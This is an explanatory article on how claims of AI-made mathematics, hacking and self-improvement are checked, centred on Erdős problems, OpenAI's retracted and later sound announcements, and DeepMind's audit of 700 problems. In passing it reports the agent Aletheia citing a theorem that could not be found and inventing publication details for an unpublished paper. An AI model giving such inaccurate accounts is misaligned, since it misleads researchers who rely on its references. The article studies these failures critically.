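# Why claims about AI hacking, mathematical breakthroughs and self-improvement often fail scrutiny, and why some survive

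## The three kinds of claim and the checks applied to them

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies, researchers and journalists regularly announce that an AI system has done something that until recently took a human expert. Three kinds of claim are common. The first is that AI has attacked computer systems, as in "An AI broke into a company's network on its own." The second is that AI has produced new mathematics, as in "An AI has solved a problem that defeated mathematicians for decades." The third is that AI is improving AI, as in "AI now does much of the work of building the next AI." Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when the improved AI goes on to make the next improvement faster or larger.

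Some of these announcements have collapsed within hours, but as of December 2026 several of the largest have held up, so it would be a mistake to dismiss them all. In May an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometric question from 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* calls it the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and has settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. The UK AI Security Institute,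 a government body, tests models' hacking ability by having them try to break into simulated company networks.

### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

In headlines, "an AI" can mean either a model or an agent. A model is a trained program that takes an input, usually text, and produces an output, such as an answer to a question. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code, in pursuit of a goal. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes agents that split a goal into smaller tasks, look things up, write and run software, inspect the output and change the plan when something goes wrong. A model can explain how attackers steal passwords, but logging in with a stolen password, looking around and trying the next machine takes an agent.

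A harness is software that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools, and checks or combines its outputs. Quanta Magazine describes how Liam Price, a hobbyist, does much the same by hand. Price asks a chatbot to solve an open problem, gives the answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeats this until something workable comes out. Companies automate the loop and can run it at a much larger scale. OpenAI, for example, reported about 10,000 agents working at once on Navier–Stokes. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose senior authors include the mathematician Terence Tao, warns against comparing a result like that with one from an openly available assistant as if the model were the only difference.

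A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Most benchmarks consist of questions with known answers, but nobody had the answers to FrontierMath Erdős when it began. It draws on the Erdős problems, more than 1,000 questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and catalogued online by Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom picked 68 unsolved problems that seemed significant and difficult, about a tenth of those still open in August 2026.

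### The five parts of a claim

Someone who announces that AI has solved a famous problem makes five statements at once:

1. The result is correct.
2. It is new.
3. The AI did it.
4. It can be repeated.
5. It means what the headline says.

Each can fail separately. Jiang and colleagues sort the evidence for AI mathematics in a similar way, under six headings, and insist that strength under one heading does not make up for missing evidence under another. For example, confirming that a proof is correct does not establish whether the theorem had already been published.

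Erdős Problem 728, a question about when certain numbers are divisible by others, shows how a claim's correctness, meaning and novelty are checked one by one. On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with Price, announced a proof. Quanta Magazine reported that GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, had found the solution and that Aristotle, a proving tool from the startup Harmonic, had certified its logic. This settled the proof's correctness, but its meaning was still in doubt. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a write-up of the proof, records that the wording on Bloom's website was vague at the time and that Barreto had settled one version of the problem, possibly not the one Erdős had in mind. Participants on the site later accepted that AI had fully resolved the problem on its own. To check novelty, a participant known as KoishiChan, who had often found old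 solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved first, searched the literature and this time found none.

Even here, GPT-5.2 had some human help, though it was hardly mathematical. Barreto and Price had been giving the model batches of Erdős problems and noticed that it made little headway when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make a problem seem easier than it was. The Riemann proof involved much more human help, coming out of months of expert-guided work with Anthropic's model Claude. By contrast, most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt, as Torres (2026) relays in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. How far a result is the AI's own work is therefore a matter of degree. Jiang and colleagues would replace the choice between "human" and "AI" with a record of who picked the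 problem, supplied definitions or references, chose among lines of attack, corrected errors and checked earlier work.

The same survey also distinguishes several strengths of repetition. Outsiders may be able to rebuild and recheck a released proof, rerun the process that produced it, or reconstruct the argument by their own route. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI kept the model internal, so outsiders can recheck the proof but cannot rerun the search that found it. Rechecking is enough to support a claim that the theorem is true, but a single success under conditions nobody else can recreate is much weaker evidence that the model can find such theorems.

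The last part, meaning, is where a sound result most easily becomes a misleading story. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of a certain function, the points where its value is zero. It is the claim that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line, where a coordinate called the real part equals 1/2. Jiang and colleagues cite a result that aimed only to rule out zeros with a real part above 7/8. That is a real theorem about the same function, but it is narrower than the hypothesis, and a reader who saw "AI and the Riemann hypothesis" in a headline could easily mistake it for a proof of the full hypothesis.

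The five parts carry over to hacking and to self-improvement, though what would satisfy each of them changes a good deal.

| Part | AI attacks computer systems | AI produces new mathematics | AI improves AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The break-in happened | The proof has no gap | Progress sped up, by a sound measure |
| New | The AI found a flaw or method that was not already public | No earlier paper contains the result | The gain goes beyond what existing tools gave |
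| The AI did it | No person steered the attack or repaired its failed steps | No mathematician supplied the key idea | The gain came from AI, rather than from more staff or more chips |
| Repeatable | The attack works again, and on other networks | Others can recheck the proof or rerun the AI | Other evaluators get a similar figure |
| Means what the headline says | A "hacked company" was a real one with working defences | The theorem is the famous one | "Self-improvement" is a loop, and more than a handy coding assistant |

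The check in the top row is easiest to apply to mathematics, because a proof is complete in itself and anyone can inspect it. The victim of a break-in may prefer to keep the traces private, and the pace of research inside a company is estimated from internal records.

### The main checks

A novelty check, such as KoishiChan's, searches the existing literature to see whether a result was already known. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) argues that current mathematical AI systems verify correctness but not novelty, and presents a system that automates the novelty check. A theorem's absence from Mathlib, the shared library of computer-checked mathematics, is not a reliable test of novelty. That test would count as new both trivial theorems that existing software can prove automatically and results that mathematicians have already published in ordinary papers.

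In proof checking, the author writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel might contain a bug, so Lean's developers advise running important proofs through several outside checkers as well, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. None of these programs can check whether the formal statement expresses the problem people cared about. If it doesn't, the error is called a misformalisation, and a valid proof of the statement proves something else.

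A contamination test checks a benchmark score by searching the model's training data for the test's questions or answers. A model that has seen the answers scores higher without being more capable. One simple safeguard is to use problems that were solved after the model's knowledge cutoff. Epoch AI (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős as solved since August, some possibly by people. The latest published knowledge cutoff of any model it had evaluated by October 29 was June 2026, before any of the solutions, so none of those models could have learned them in training.

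Full reporting of attempts means publishing the failures along with the successes. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team announced that its best agent had resolved 9 open Erdős problems. Quanta Magazine reports that the same announcement gave the number attempted, 353, which makes the success rate about 2.5%. Nine solutions at a few hundred dollars per problem is still remarkable, but a reader who saw only the successes could think the agent can solve any Erdős problem. Jiang and colleagues cite audits which found that many evaluations of agents left out failed, crashed or skipped runs, and that counting those runs differently could materially change the score.

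Independent replication means that people who did not make the claim, and do not depend on those who did, get the same result. King notes that repeating an experiment on different equipment can separate a real effect from a quirk of the instrument, and the same reasoning applies well outside the laboratory. Some claims are much harder to replicate than others. Dozens of people rebuilt the Riemann proof's code within about a day of its release, but nobody can restage a one-time cyberattack on a network that its owner has since repaired.

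Without agreed definitions, some claims cannot be proved wrong. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but its definitions conflict, so two people can look at the same system and disagree about whether it is AGI. King tries to prevent similar confusion in science by defining an "AI scientist" as a system that generates hypotheses, designs experiments and sees them carried out, interprets the results and revises its theories. A language model does not qualify just by writing a research paper. The definition is debatable, but people can test a system against it.

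### False, overstated and uncheckable claims

A claim is false when one of its parts is untrue as stated. Early on Christmas Day 2025, Barreto posted a proof for Erdős Problem 333 and wrote that, to the best of the pair's knowledge, this was the first time an AI had fully autonomously resolved an Erdős problem that humans had not. According to Quanta Magazine, another user pointed a few hours later to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had already resolved it. The paper disproved the claim of novelty without anyone needing to find an error in the proof. Barreto promptly admitted the mistake and urged everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly.

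An overstated claim is harder to catch because every checkable fact in it may be true. Suppose a company announces that its AI has solved a problem open for 50 years. Quite possibly nobody had tried to solve it, but readers will picture 50 years of failed attempts. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* summarises Tao's caveats that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that many of the easier ones never received serious study. Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* quotes Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, who calls the results that AI mathematics startups rush to announce "mostly correct and also not very interesting". Proof checking can't detect this sort of overstatement, so the check has to come from someone who knows the field well enough to say how hard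 the problem was and who cared about it.

Other claims cannot be checked because whoever makes them, or whoever owns the data, withholds the evidence. Such claims may still be true, but readers often confuse being uncheckable with being false. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests on unusually deep access to the company. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed, as far as it could, the kinds of evidence they covered. It also cautioned that much of the hidden material could plausibly be read in more than one way. Outsiders must therefore rely on METR's judgement, which they cannot check, although it is much more credible than a company's word about itself.

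Outsiders can sometimes check only part of a claim. Anyone can examine the Navier–Stokes proof, but not how OpenAI's agents arrived at it. *A Modest Proposal*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, urges mathematicians to demand that OpenAI document which agents and training data it used, what prompts it gave the agents and when. The answers would help show who deserves credit and how much the AI did, but would not affect whether the theorem is true. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* complains more broadly about results that arrive by press release or blog post, often with no paper and without the information specialists need to evaluate them. The timing of the publicity then depends on the market, and the public forms its opinion before mathematicians can examine the results.

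## How a laboratory result becomes a headline

### Ten literature finds become ten solved problems

On October 12, 2025, Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". His example was Erdős Problem 339, which the model had "solved" (his quotation marks) by finding that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) describes the claims that followed. Mark Sellke, also at OpenAI, said that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of which, he said, had been open for decades.

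Weil's claim differed from Sellke's by only a few words. Sellke had described the problems as "listed as open", which on Bloom's website means that Bloom does not know of a paper that solves them. Weil called them "previously unsolved", which was false. The listings could not have been decades old, since Bloom had started the website less than three years before. "Found" was accurate in the sense that GPT-5 had located existing solutions, but without the words "literature search", most readers would think it had worked them out. The Decoder points out that Bubeck, who knew what GPT-5 had contributed, also used the phrase "found solutions".

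Bloom replied that the post was "a dramatic misrepresentation" and that GPT-5 had found references Bloom had not known about. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Weil's post was removed, and OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised. Yann LeCun, Meta's AI chief, joked that they had been "Hoisted by their own GPTards". Even reports of the correction differ on Bloom's wording. Nusca and eWeek quote "misrepresentation", while The Decoder quotes "misinterpretation", which would put some of the blame on readers.

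On November 20 OpenAI published a much better account of the same work, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, by Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), including Sellke and Weil. The paper reports that GPT-5 located "previously published solutions" to ten problems that the website had not marked as solved. It also reports partial progress in existing papers on ten other problems, one fewer than in October. For every problem listed as open, the team gave GPT-5 a link or a screenshot and told it to search the internet for a solution, whatever the website said.

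The searches are impressive even when described accurately. About 700 later works cite the 100-page paper that Problem 339 comes from, and GPT-5 Pro found the one containing the solution on the first query. The solution to Problem 1043 was in a brief aside between two theorems in a 1961 paper. Most of the underlying work was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained. GPT-5 also produced a new idea for Problem 848, and Bubeck and colleagues share credit for the solution with three people who had commented on the website.

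Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had been curious for years about a question in coding theory, and thought they had an exact answer, half of it proved by GPT-5. They soon learned that Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, had published the answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's half was exactly Alon's proof. Guruswami and Gopalan were not promoting a product, so researchers can evidently mistake an old result for a new one even without commercial pressure.

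### The unit distance announcement

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a simple square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Erdős showed that a grid with carefully chosen spacing does slightly better, with the number of pairs growing like n raised to an exponent that is a little above 1 but falls towards 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount, and the model constructed arrangements that do, for infinitely many values of n. The model's proof did not specify that amount, but Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that it can be 0.014. The best known upper limit on the exponent is 4/3, so the true rate of growth is still unknown.

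Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain the proof more briefly in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Erdős's grid can be described using the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with the integers of larger and larger number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions with solutions of polynomial equations. The integers of each field form a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions, where each coordinate is itself a point in a plane. In the right lattice, a great many steps between lattice points have length 1 in every coordinate. Keeping only one coordinate turns each of these steps into a pair of points in the plane one unit apart.

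As the dimension rises, the number of lattice points in a window of fixed size grows exponentially. So does the number of unit steps from a typical point, even after allowing for steps that leave the window. The number of steps per point is therefore at least a fixed power of the number of points, which is the excess that Erdős thought impossible. Theorems from the 1960s show that there are fields in which the lattice points do not thin out too much as the dimension rises. Sawin explains that people might have missed this because any single fixed field of the suitable kind gives Erdős's old bound again, so nothing suggests that a sequence of growing fields would do better.

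OpenAI handled this result very differently from the one in October. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the team gave the model the problem about two weeks before the announcement and privately asked outside mathematicians to verify the proof. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, credits Lijie Chen with running the model and Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney with checking its proof. Sellke and Sawhney then asked Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory and was soon convinced the proof was correct. Nine mathematicians, including Litt, wrote the companion paper without the company's direct involvement. OpenAI released it with the original proof and an abridged record of the model's reasoning. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem*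 noted the contrast with the company's "earlier missteps".

Bloom, who had corrected Weil seven months earlier, was one of the nine. On April 16 he had put the unit distance problem on a list of the top ten Erdős problems, partly to answer people who had concluded from AI's early successes that all Erdős problems were trivial and neglected. Its place on the list made it very hard to argue that the problem was open only because nobody had tried to solve it. Timothy Gowers, who holds a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, would have recommended the paper to the Annals of Mathematics without hesitation.

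Even so, the claim was misunderstood at least once as it spread. Gowers first heard about it from Bubeck on a video call and thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. It seemed to Gowers that a proof would need a major new idea, whereas a model might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Gowers spent the evening coming to terms with the thought that AI might soon make mathematicians unnecessary. An email the next morning explained that the model had disproved the conjecture, "which came as a big relief". The result was true, and no journalist or press office was involved in the misunderstanding.

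Alon and colleagues also include some criticism. Bloom asks whether the proof has taught mathematicians anything new about the problem and answers with a "moderated yes", which OpenAI quotes in its announcement. The quotation stops just before Bloom adds that some people in the field may be disappointed, since the proof introduces no powerful new geometric tools. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard objects that the AI's paper does not properly cite closely related earlier work. She also warns that readers can't learn from one success how often AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof.

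As with Navier–Stokes, outsiders depend on OpenAI for part of the story of how the model found the proof. Scientific American reports that no outside expert had seen the model's original output, only an edited version of its reasoning. Alon and colleagues note that the model produced the proof's mathematics in one shot, and that people then improved the exposition using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) gives the story some support. It put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a harness and ran it on the same problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, this produced a 22-page draft with the same central construction. The run came after OpenAI's announcement, so the researchers already knew which way the answer went, but the result suggests that a model can reach the idea without looking it up.

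### Incentives to publicise

OpenAI had much the same reasons to want attention in October as in May. Quanta Magazine describes AI's solutions to Erdős problems as in effect a series of "PR coups" for technology companies. These companies also watch each other closely, and Hassabis and LeCun both worked for OpenAI's competitors when they mocked Weil's post. Results also help sell products. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI timed its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture to coincide with the full public release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that found it.

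AI companies that want to hire leading mathematicians also have good reason to be known for solving famous problems. Alon told Quanta Magazine that first-rate mathematicians have left universities for AI companies partly for the pay and partly because "maybe this is where the action now is". In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who co-wrote the companion paper with eight others, received the Fields Medal and announced a move to OpenAI on the same day. The move is a poor reason to doubt Tsimerman's praise for the proof in May, which other experts shared.

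Social media lets people act on these incentives before anyone has checked their claims. Weil could reach a huge audience without a paper, a referee or an editor, and reporters have their own reasons to repeat such posts. A researcher interviewed in Tech Policy Press' *How to study the phenomenon of tech hype* gives the example of a journalist who sees a very big statement from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and wants people to click on the article. The correction also spread quickly. Bloom answered Weil in public, and by October 20, eight days after Bubeck's first post, eWeek and Fortune had both reported that the claim had failed.

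The sums at stake grew in 2026. On June 4 Anthropic published an essay warning that AI might soon be able to design and build its own successors, and arguing that the world should have the option of slowing down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* points out that the company had confidentially filed to list its shares only days earlier, and had recently raised money at a valuation close to $1 trillion. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on the self-improvement "hype train". Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not think the essay was a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic may also want to influence regulation. To sceptics, such warnings can look like a way to draw regulators' attention to the most advanced AI while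 the company keeps racing towards it.

These motives are real, but they do not show that the claims are false. OpenAI wanted good publicity in both October and May, but only the May claim was right. Hassabis had an obvious interest in embarrassing OpenAI, but he was right to call the October claim embarrassing. Anthropic's warning came at a convenient time for the company, but METR's later finding that progress there had sped up gives the warning some support, though faster progress is far from AI building its own successors.

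A company's motives matter most when it withholds the evidence for its claims. In April Anthropic declined to release a model called Mythos, saying that it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. The podcaster Rob Wiblin saw this as a sacrifice, since selling the model would probably have brought in enormous revenue. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that Anthropic might instead have been building excitement about a model that was not ready, ahead of its share listing. Either motive would explain the decision, so outsiders would have to test the model to show which account is right.

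### Where exaggeration enters the news

To test the common belief that journalists are to blame for exaggerated science news, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, studied 462 press releases about health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared the releases with the research papers behind them and with the 668 news stories that followed. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper did. For example, if a paper reports that people under more stress drink more wine, a release or news story that says wine causes stress is exaggerated.

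| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases with it | Share of news stories with it when the release had it | Share of news stories with it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger claim of cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or laboratory result applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration, but most of it was already in the press releases. News stories were much more likely to exaggerate when the press release did. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some findings may tempt both press officers and reporters to exaggerate.

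Exaggerating did not clearly win more coverage either. Of the releases with an exaggerated causal claim, 57% got at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, a follow-up study, also found no evidence that exaggeration brings more coverage. Releases with exaggerated advice got coverage less often than the others, 34% against 53%. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* suggests that most exaggeration is not deliberate and comes from trying to write something short, clear and striking about complicated research.

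British university press offices in 2011 were quite different from AI companies, so the percentages should not be applied to them, but the October episode fits the pattern. The exaggeration was complete before any reporter wrote about the result. It arose when one person at OpenAI summarised a colleague's result in a more striking way. Sumner and colleagues could compare each press release with a research paper, but readers of Weil's post had no paper to check it against, because OpenAI's did not appear until more than a month after the first posts.

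Critics can spread exaggeration too. Lee Vinsel, who studies science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that depends on the hype it attacks and adds to it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its makers claim, applies the idea to software sold as reading people's emotions. Campaigners who want to ban such software only in certain settings, because it is too invasive there, accept the makers' claim that it works. The authors fear that this could speed up its use elsewhere, such as in hiring. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast page on Vinsel's idea, adds that predictions of ruin often come from people who are selling something.

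Someone who read Weil's post and warned that GPT-5 was about to put number theorists out of work would have been spreading criti-hype, even if they were hostile to OpenAI. But Vinsel's argument applies only to inflated claims, and readers can't tell from a warning's tone whether the claim behind it is inflated. Gowers, for example, worried about the future of mathematics after reading the unit distance proof, which experts had already checked.

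## Whether a solved mathematical problem was open, and was the one intended

A proof can be correct and still not solve an open problem. Someone may have solved the problem already, as with Weil's ten problems in October 2025, or the proof may answer a different question from the one the problem's author meant to ask. Both are common among the Erdős problems, where mathematicians have documented them unusually well.

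### What "open" means in a catalogue

As the October episode showed, "open" on Bloom's website means only that Bloom knows of no solution, and Bloom advises readers to search for one themselves before putting in much work. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a blunter definition from OpenAI's November paper: in practice, "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician looked on the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

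That search is hard to do well because Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and scattered problems across many disorganised sources. Bubeck and colleagues report that mathematicians have wasted a fair amount of effort on questions that turned out to have known answers. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, before the rush of AI solutions, 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved" on the site. Quanta Magazine notes that some of them had been solved years earlier. In the months after October 2025, AI tools helped move about 100 more, mostly by searching the literature, according to Scientific American. By October 17, 2026, 576 of 1,221 problems had been resolved, according to *Erdős problems in the AI era*.

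Obscure problems are the most likely to have forgotten solutions. When someone solves a famous problem, the people who have worked on it notice and tell each other. The solution to an obscure one may be a passing remark in a paper about something else, whose authors had never heard of the problem, so searching for Erdős's name or wording turns up nothing. The solution can even predate the problem, as with Problem 707, which Erdős posed decades after Marshall Hall published a counterexample in 1947.

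The problems that AI solved first were mostly easy, so somebody had probably already solved them in passing. Feng and colleagues find it "highly plausible" that people had already discovered every AI solution that still seemed new in January 2026, but had never published them because they did not seem important enough. Mathematicians working without AI very rarely announce such redundant results, because they seldom announce anything so simple.

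### DeepMind's audit of 700 problems

Feng and colleagues, a team led by Google DeepMind, ran the most informative test of how much this matters. From December 2 to 9, 2025, they gave all 700 problems then marked open to Aletheia, an agent built on the company's Gemini Deep Think model. Aletheia's verifier, which checks answers in ordinary mathematical prose, passed 212 as possibly correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed these to 27 for a smaller group of experts to review. The experts consulted outsiders when an answer was right but might not be new.

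| Stage | Answers left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 | – |
| Passed by Aletheia's own verifier | 212 | 488 (70%) |
| Clear enough for people to grade | 200 | 12 (6%) |
| Technically correct | 63 | 137 (69%) |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 50 (79%) |
| Apparently new | 5 | 8 (62%) |

The drop from 700 to 212 is the least informative, since nobody graded the 488 rejected answers and some may have been right. Among the later steps, the largest proportional loss came from correct answers that didn't address the intended question. A perfect proof checker would have removed the 137 flawed answers and passed the other 63, but only 5 of those (8%) were new answers to the intended questions.

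The eight answers lost at the last stage were to problems that already had published solutions. Aletheia found the published solution to five of them. It worked out its own answers to the other three, and the human auditors later found solutions in the literature. Of the five apparently new results, only two settle a whole problem, while the other three settle one part of a problem with several parts. Jiang and colleagues therefore warn against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate. The 13 include published solutions that Aletheia looked up, and nobody had established that all 700 problems were open.

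The slowest part of the work for Feng and colleagues was finding out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem, rather than checking that it was correct. They at one point counted nine new solutions, then dropped four, leaving five, though they found no mathematical error in the four they dropped. They dropped some only after showing the solutions privately to outside experts. They call their final classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty", which seems right, because *LeanMarathon* (2026), a June paper on writing proofs in Lean, and Quanta Magazine's August article both put the number of new solutions at four.

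AI is very useful for this kind of search, but people have to check what it finds. In its answer to Problem 652, Aletheia cited a theorem from a 1992 paper that the team could not find, although a 1998 paper by the same two mathematicians contains a similar theorem with different exponents. For Problem 1105, it found the right solution but invented publication details for a paper that is still unpublished.

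The team judged that none of the five new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. The best was probably the answer to Problem 1051. Aletheia proved that if increasing whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … grow fast enough, roughly squaring at each step, then the sum of the fractions 1/(a₁a₂), 1/(a₂a₃), … is always irrational. Mathematicians then worked with Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think to generalise this into a result that did make a paper.

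### Problems that someone had already solved

Problem 333, which Barreto announced on Christmas Day, is about a set A of whole numbers for which the share of numbers up to N belonging to A falls towards zero as N grows. In 1980 Erdős asked whether there is always a set B, with far fewer than √N members up to N, such that every number in A is the sum of two numbers in B. He and Donald Newman had proved in 1977 that for most finite sets of a suitable size, B cannot be that small. Joining infinitely many such finite sets, spaced far apart, gives a set A for which the answer is no. Erdős apparently did not notice that the answer followed from the 1977 theorem.

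KoishiChan posted the Christmas Day correction, but it came from the DeepMind team. They already knew about the 1977 paper because an AI, Aletheia, had cited it in a literature search earlier that month, so they could tell that the other AI's result was a rediscovery. Barreto is now a co-author of the audit.

Problem 397 had an even humbler source. It concerns the central binomial coefficients, which count the ways to choose m objects from 2m and begin 2, 6, 20, 70, 252, 924. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether there are only finitely many ways to make a product of some of these numbers equal a product of others. Aletheia found infinitely many. In the simplest, the 3rd, 4th and 50th numbers have the same product as the 2nd, 6th and 49th. This holds because the 50th number is 3.96 times the 49th, and 20 × 70 × 3.96 and 6 × 924 both equal 5,544.

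GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle later found the same counterexample independently. Then someone noticed that the question was nearly identical to one China had used in 2012 to select its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) identifies the Chinese problem as the third on the first day of the test. On a forum where competitors discuss such tests, one person had called it "too easy". Feng and colleagues gave up any claim to priority and concluded that solving an open Erdős problem "can be almost a triviality, depending on the problem".

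### Answers to the wrong problem

On November 30, 2025, word spread that Aristotle had proved Problem 124 in Lean by itself. Nguyễn (2025) asked whether this was a big deal in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's forum. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, answered that "before everyone goes crazy", someone who knew the Erdős problems had to confirm that the statement was the right one, and someone had to make sure that the literature didn't already contain a solution.

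Bloom joined the thread about three hours later. Aristotle's proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked, but Erdős had also asked a harder version, which the proof does not appear to address. The harder version is in a 1996 paper with three co-authors. The easier one is in two fairly obscure collections from 1997, where Erdős left out a condition, and without it the answer follows from a known result. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it, but admitted that this was pure speculation.

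The problem had in a sense been open for nearly 30 years, but Bloom doubted that anyone had thought seriously about it in that time. He had only copied it onto the website himself. He also thought it might well have appeared in a competition, in which case the solution could have been in Aristotle's training data.

Problem 75 shows how hard a misstatement can be to notice. It is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours its points need so that every line joins two points of different colours. Erdős asked whether a graph can have chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, even though every large finite piece of it contains many points with no lines between them. Aletheia correctly answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. Another of DeepMind's internal models proved a stronger statement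 that Erdős had also asked about.

The team then learned from outside experts that Erdős had meant a graph that also has only ℵ₁ points. The second model's construction uses a far larger graph, which this condition would have ruled out. Bloom's website had accurately copied the question from a 1995 paper in which Erdős himself left the condition out. He had stated the question correctly in two other papers, one of them from 1982. The 1982 paper also contained essentially the second model's argument, so the proof was not new, and it did not answer the intended question. Formalizing the 1995 wording in Lean would have kept Erdős's mistake.

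Most of the audit's 50 correct but meaningless answers came from ambiguous terms or misstated problems. Bloom's site explains the conventions behind certain technical terms, but the team had not given Aletheia these explanations, so it often picked another legitimate meaning. In other cases the website or Erdős's own papers had dropped or garbled a condition, which made the problem too easy. An agent that had read the site's conventions would probably have given fewer meaningless answers, so the 79% reflects the team's setup as much as Erdős's wording.

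### "Subconscious plagiarism"

An AI model may reproduce an argument from its training data without any sign that it is doing so. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism". They searched Aletheia's logs and found that it had not opened the existing solutions to the three problems it seemed to have solved independently. Its construction for Problem 659, about arranging points so that few different distances occur, is essentially the same as one in a 2014 blog post by the mathematician Adam Sheffer. The logs show that Aletheia never read the post during the run, but they don't record what the model absorbed in training.

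Feng and colleagues are most suspicious about Problem 1089, where they consider subconscious plagiarism very likely. The problem is to find how many points one can place in a space of d dimensions before there must be at least n different distances between them. For large d, the answer is close to dⁿ⁻¹ divided by (n − 1)!, the product of the whole numbers up to n − 1. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had solved it in a remark in a 1981 paper, seemingly without realising that they had answered a question of Erdős's. Aletheia never opened that paper, but it mentioned the sequel many times.

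The result isn't new whether the AI recalled the proof or found it independently, because the Bannais had it first. But the distinction matters a lot for judging the AI's ability, since recalling a proof is much easier than finding one. It also affects credit, because an author who doesn't know where an argument came from can't cite the source.

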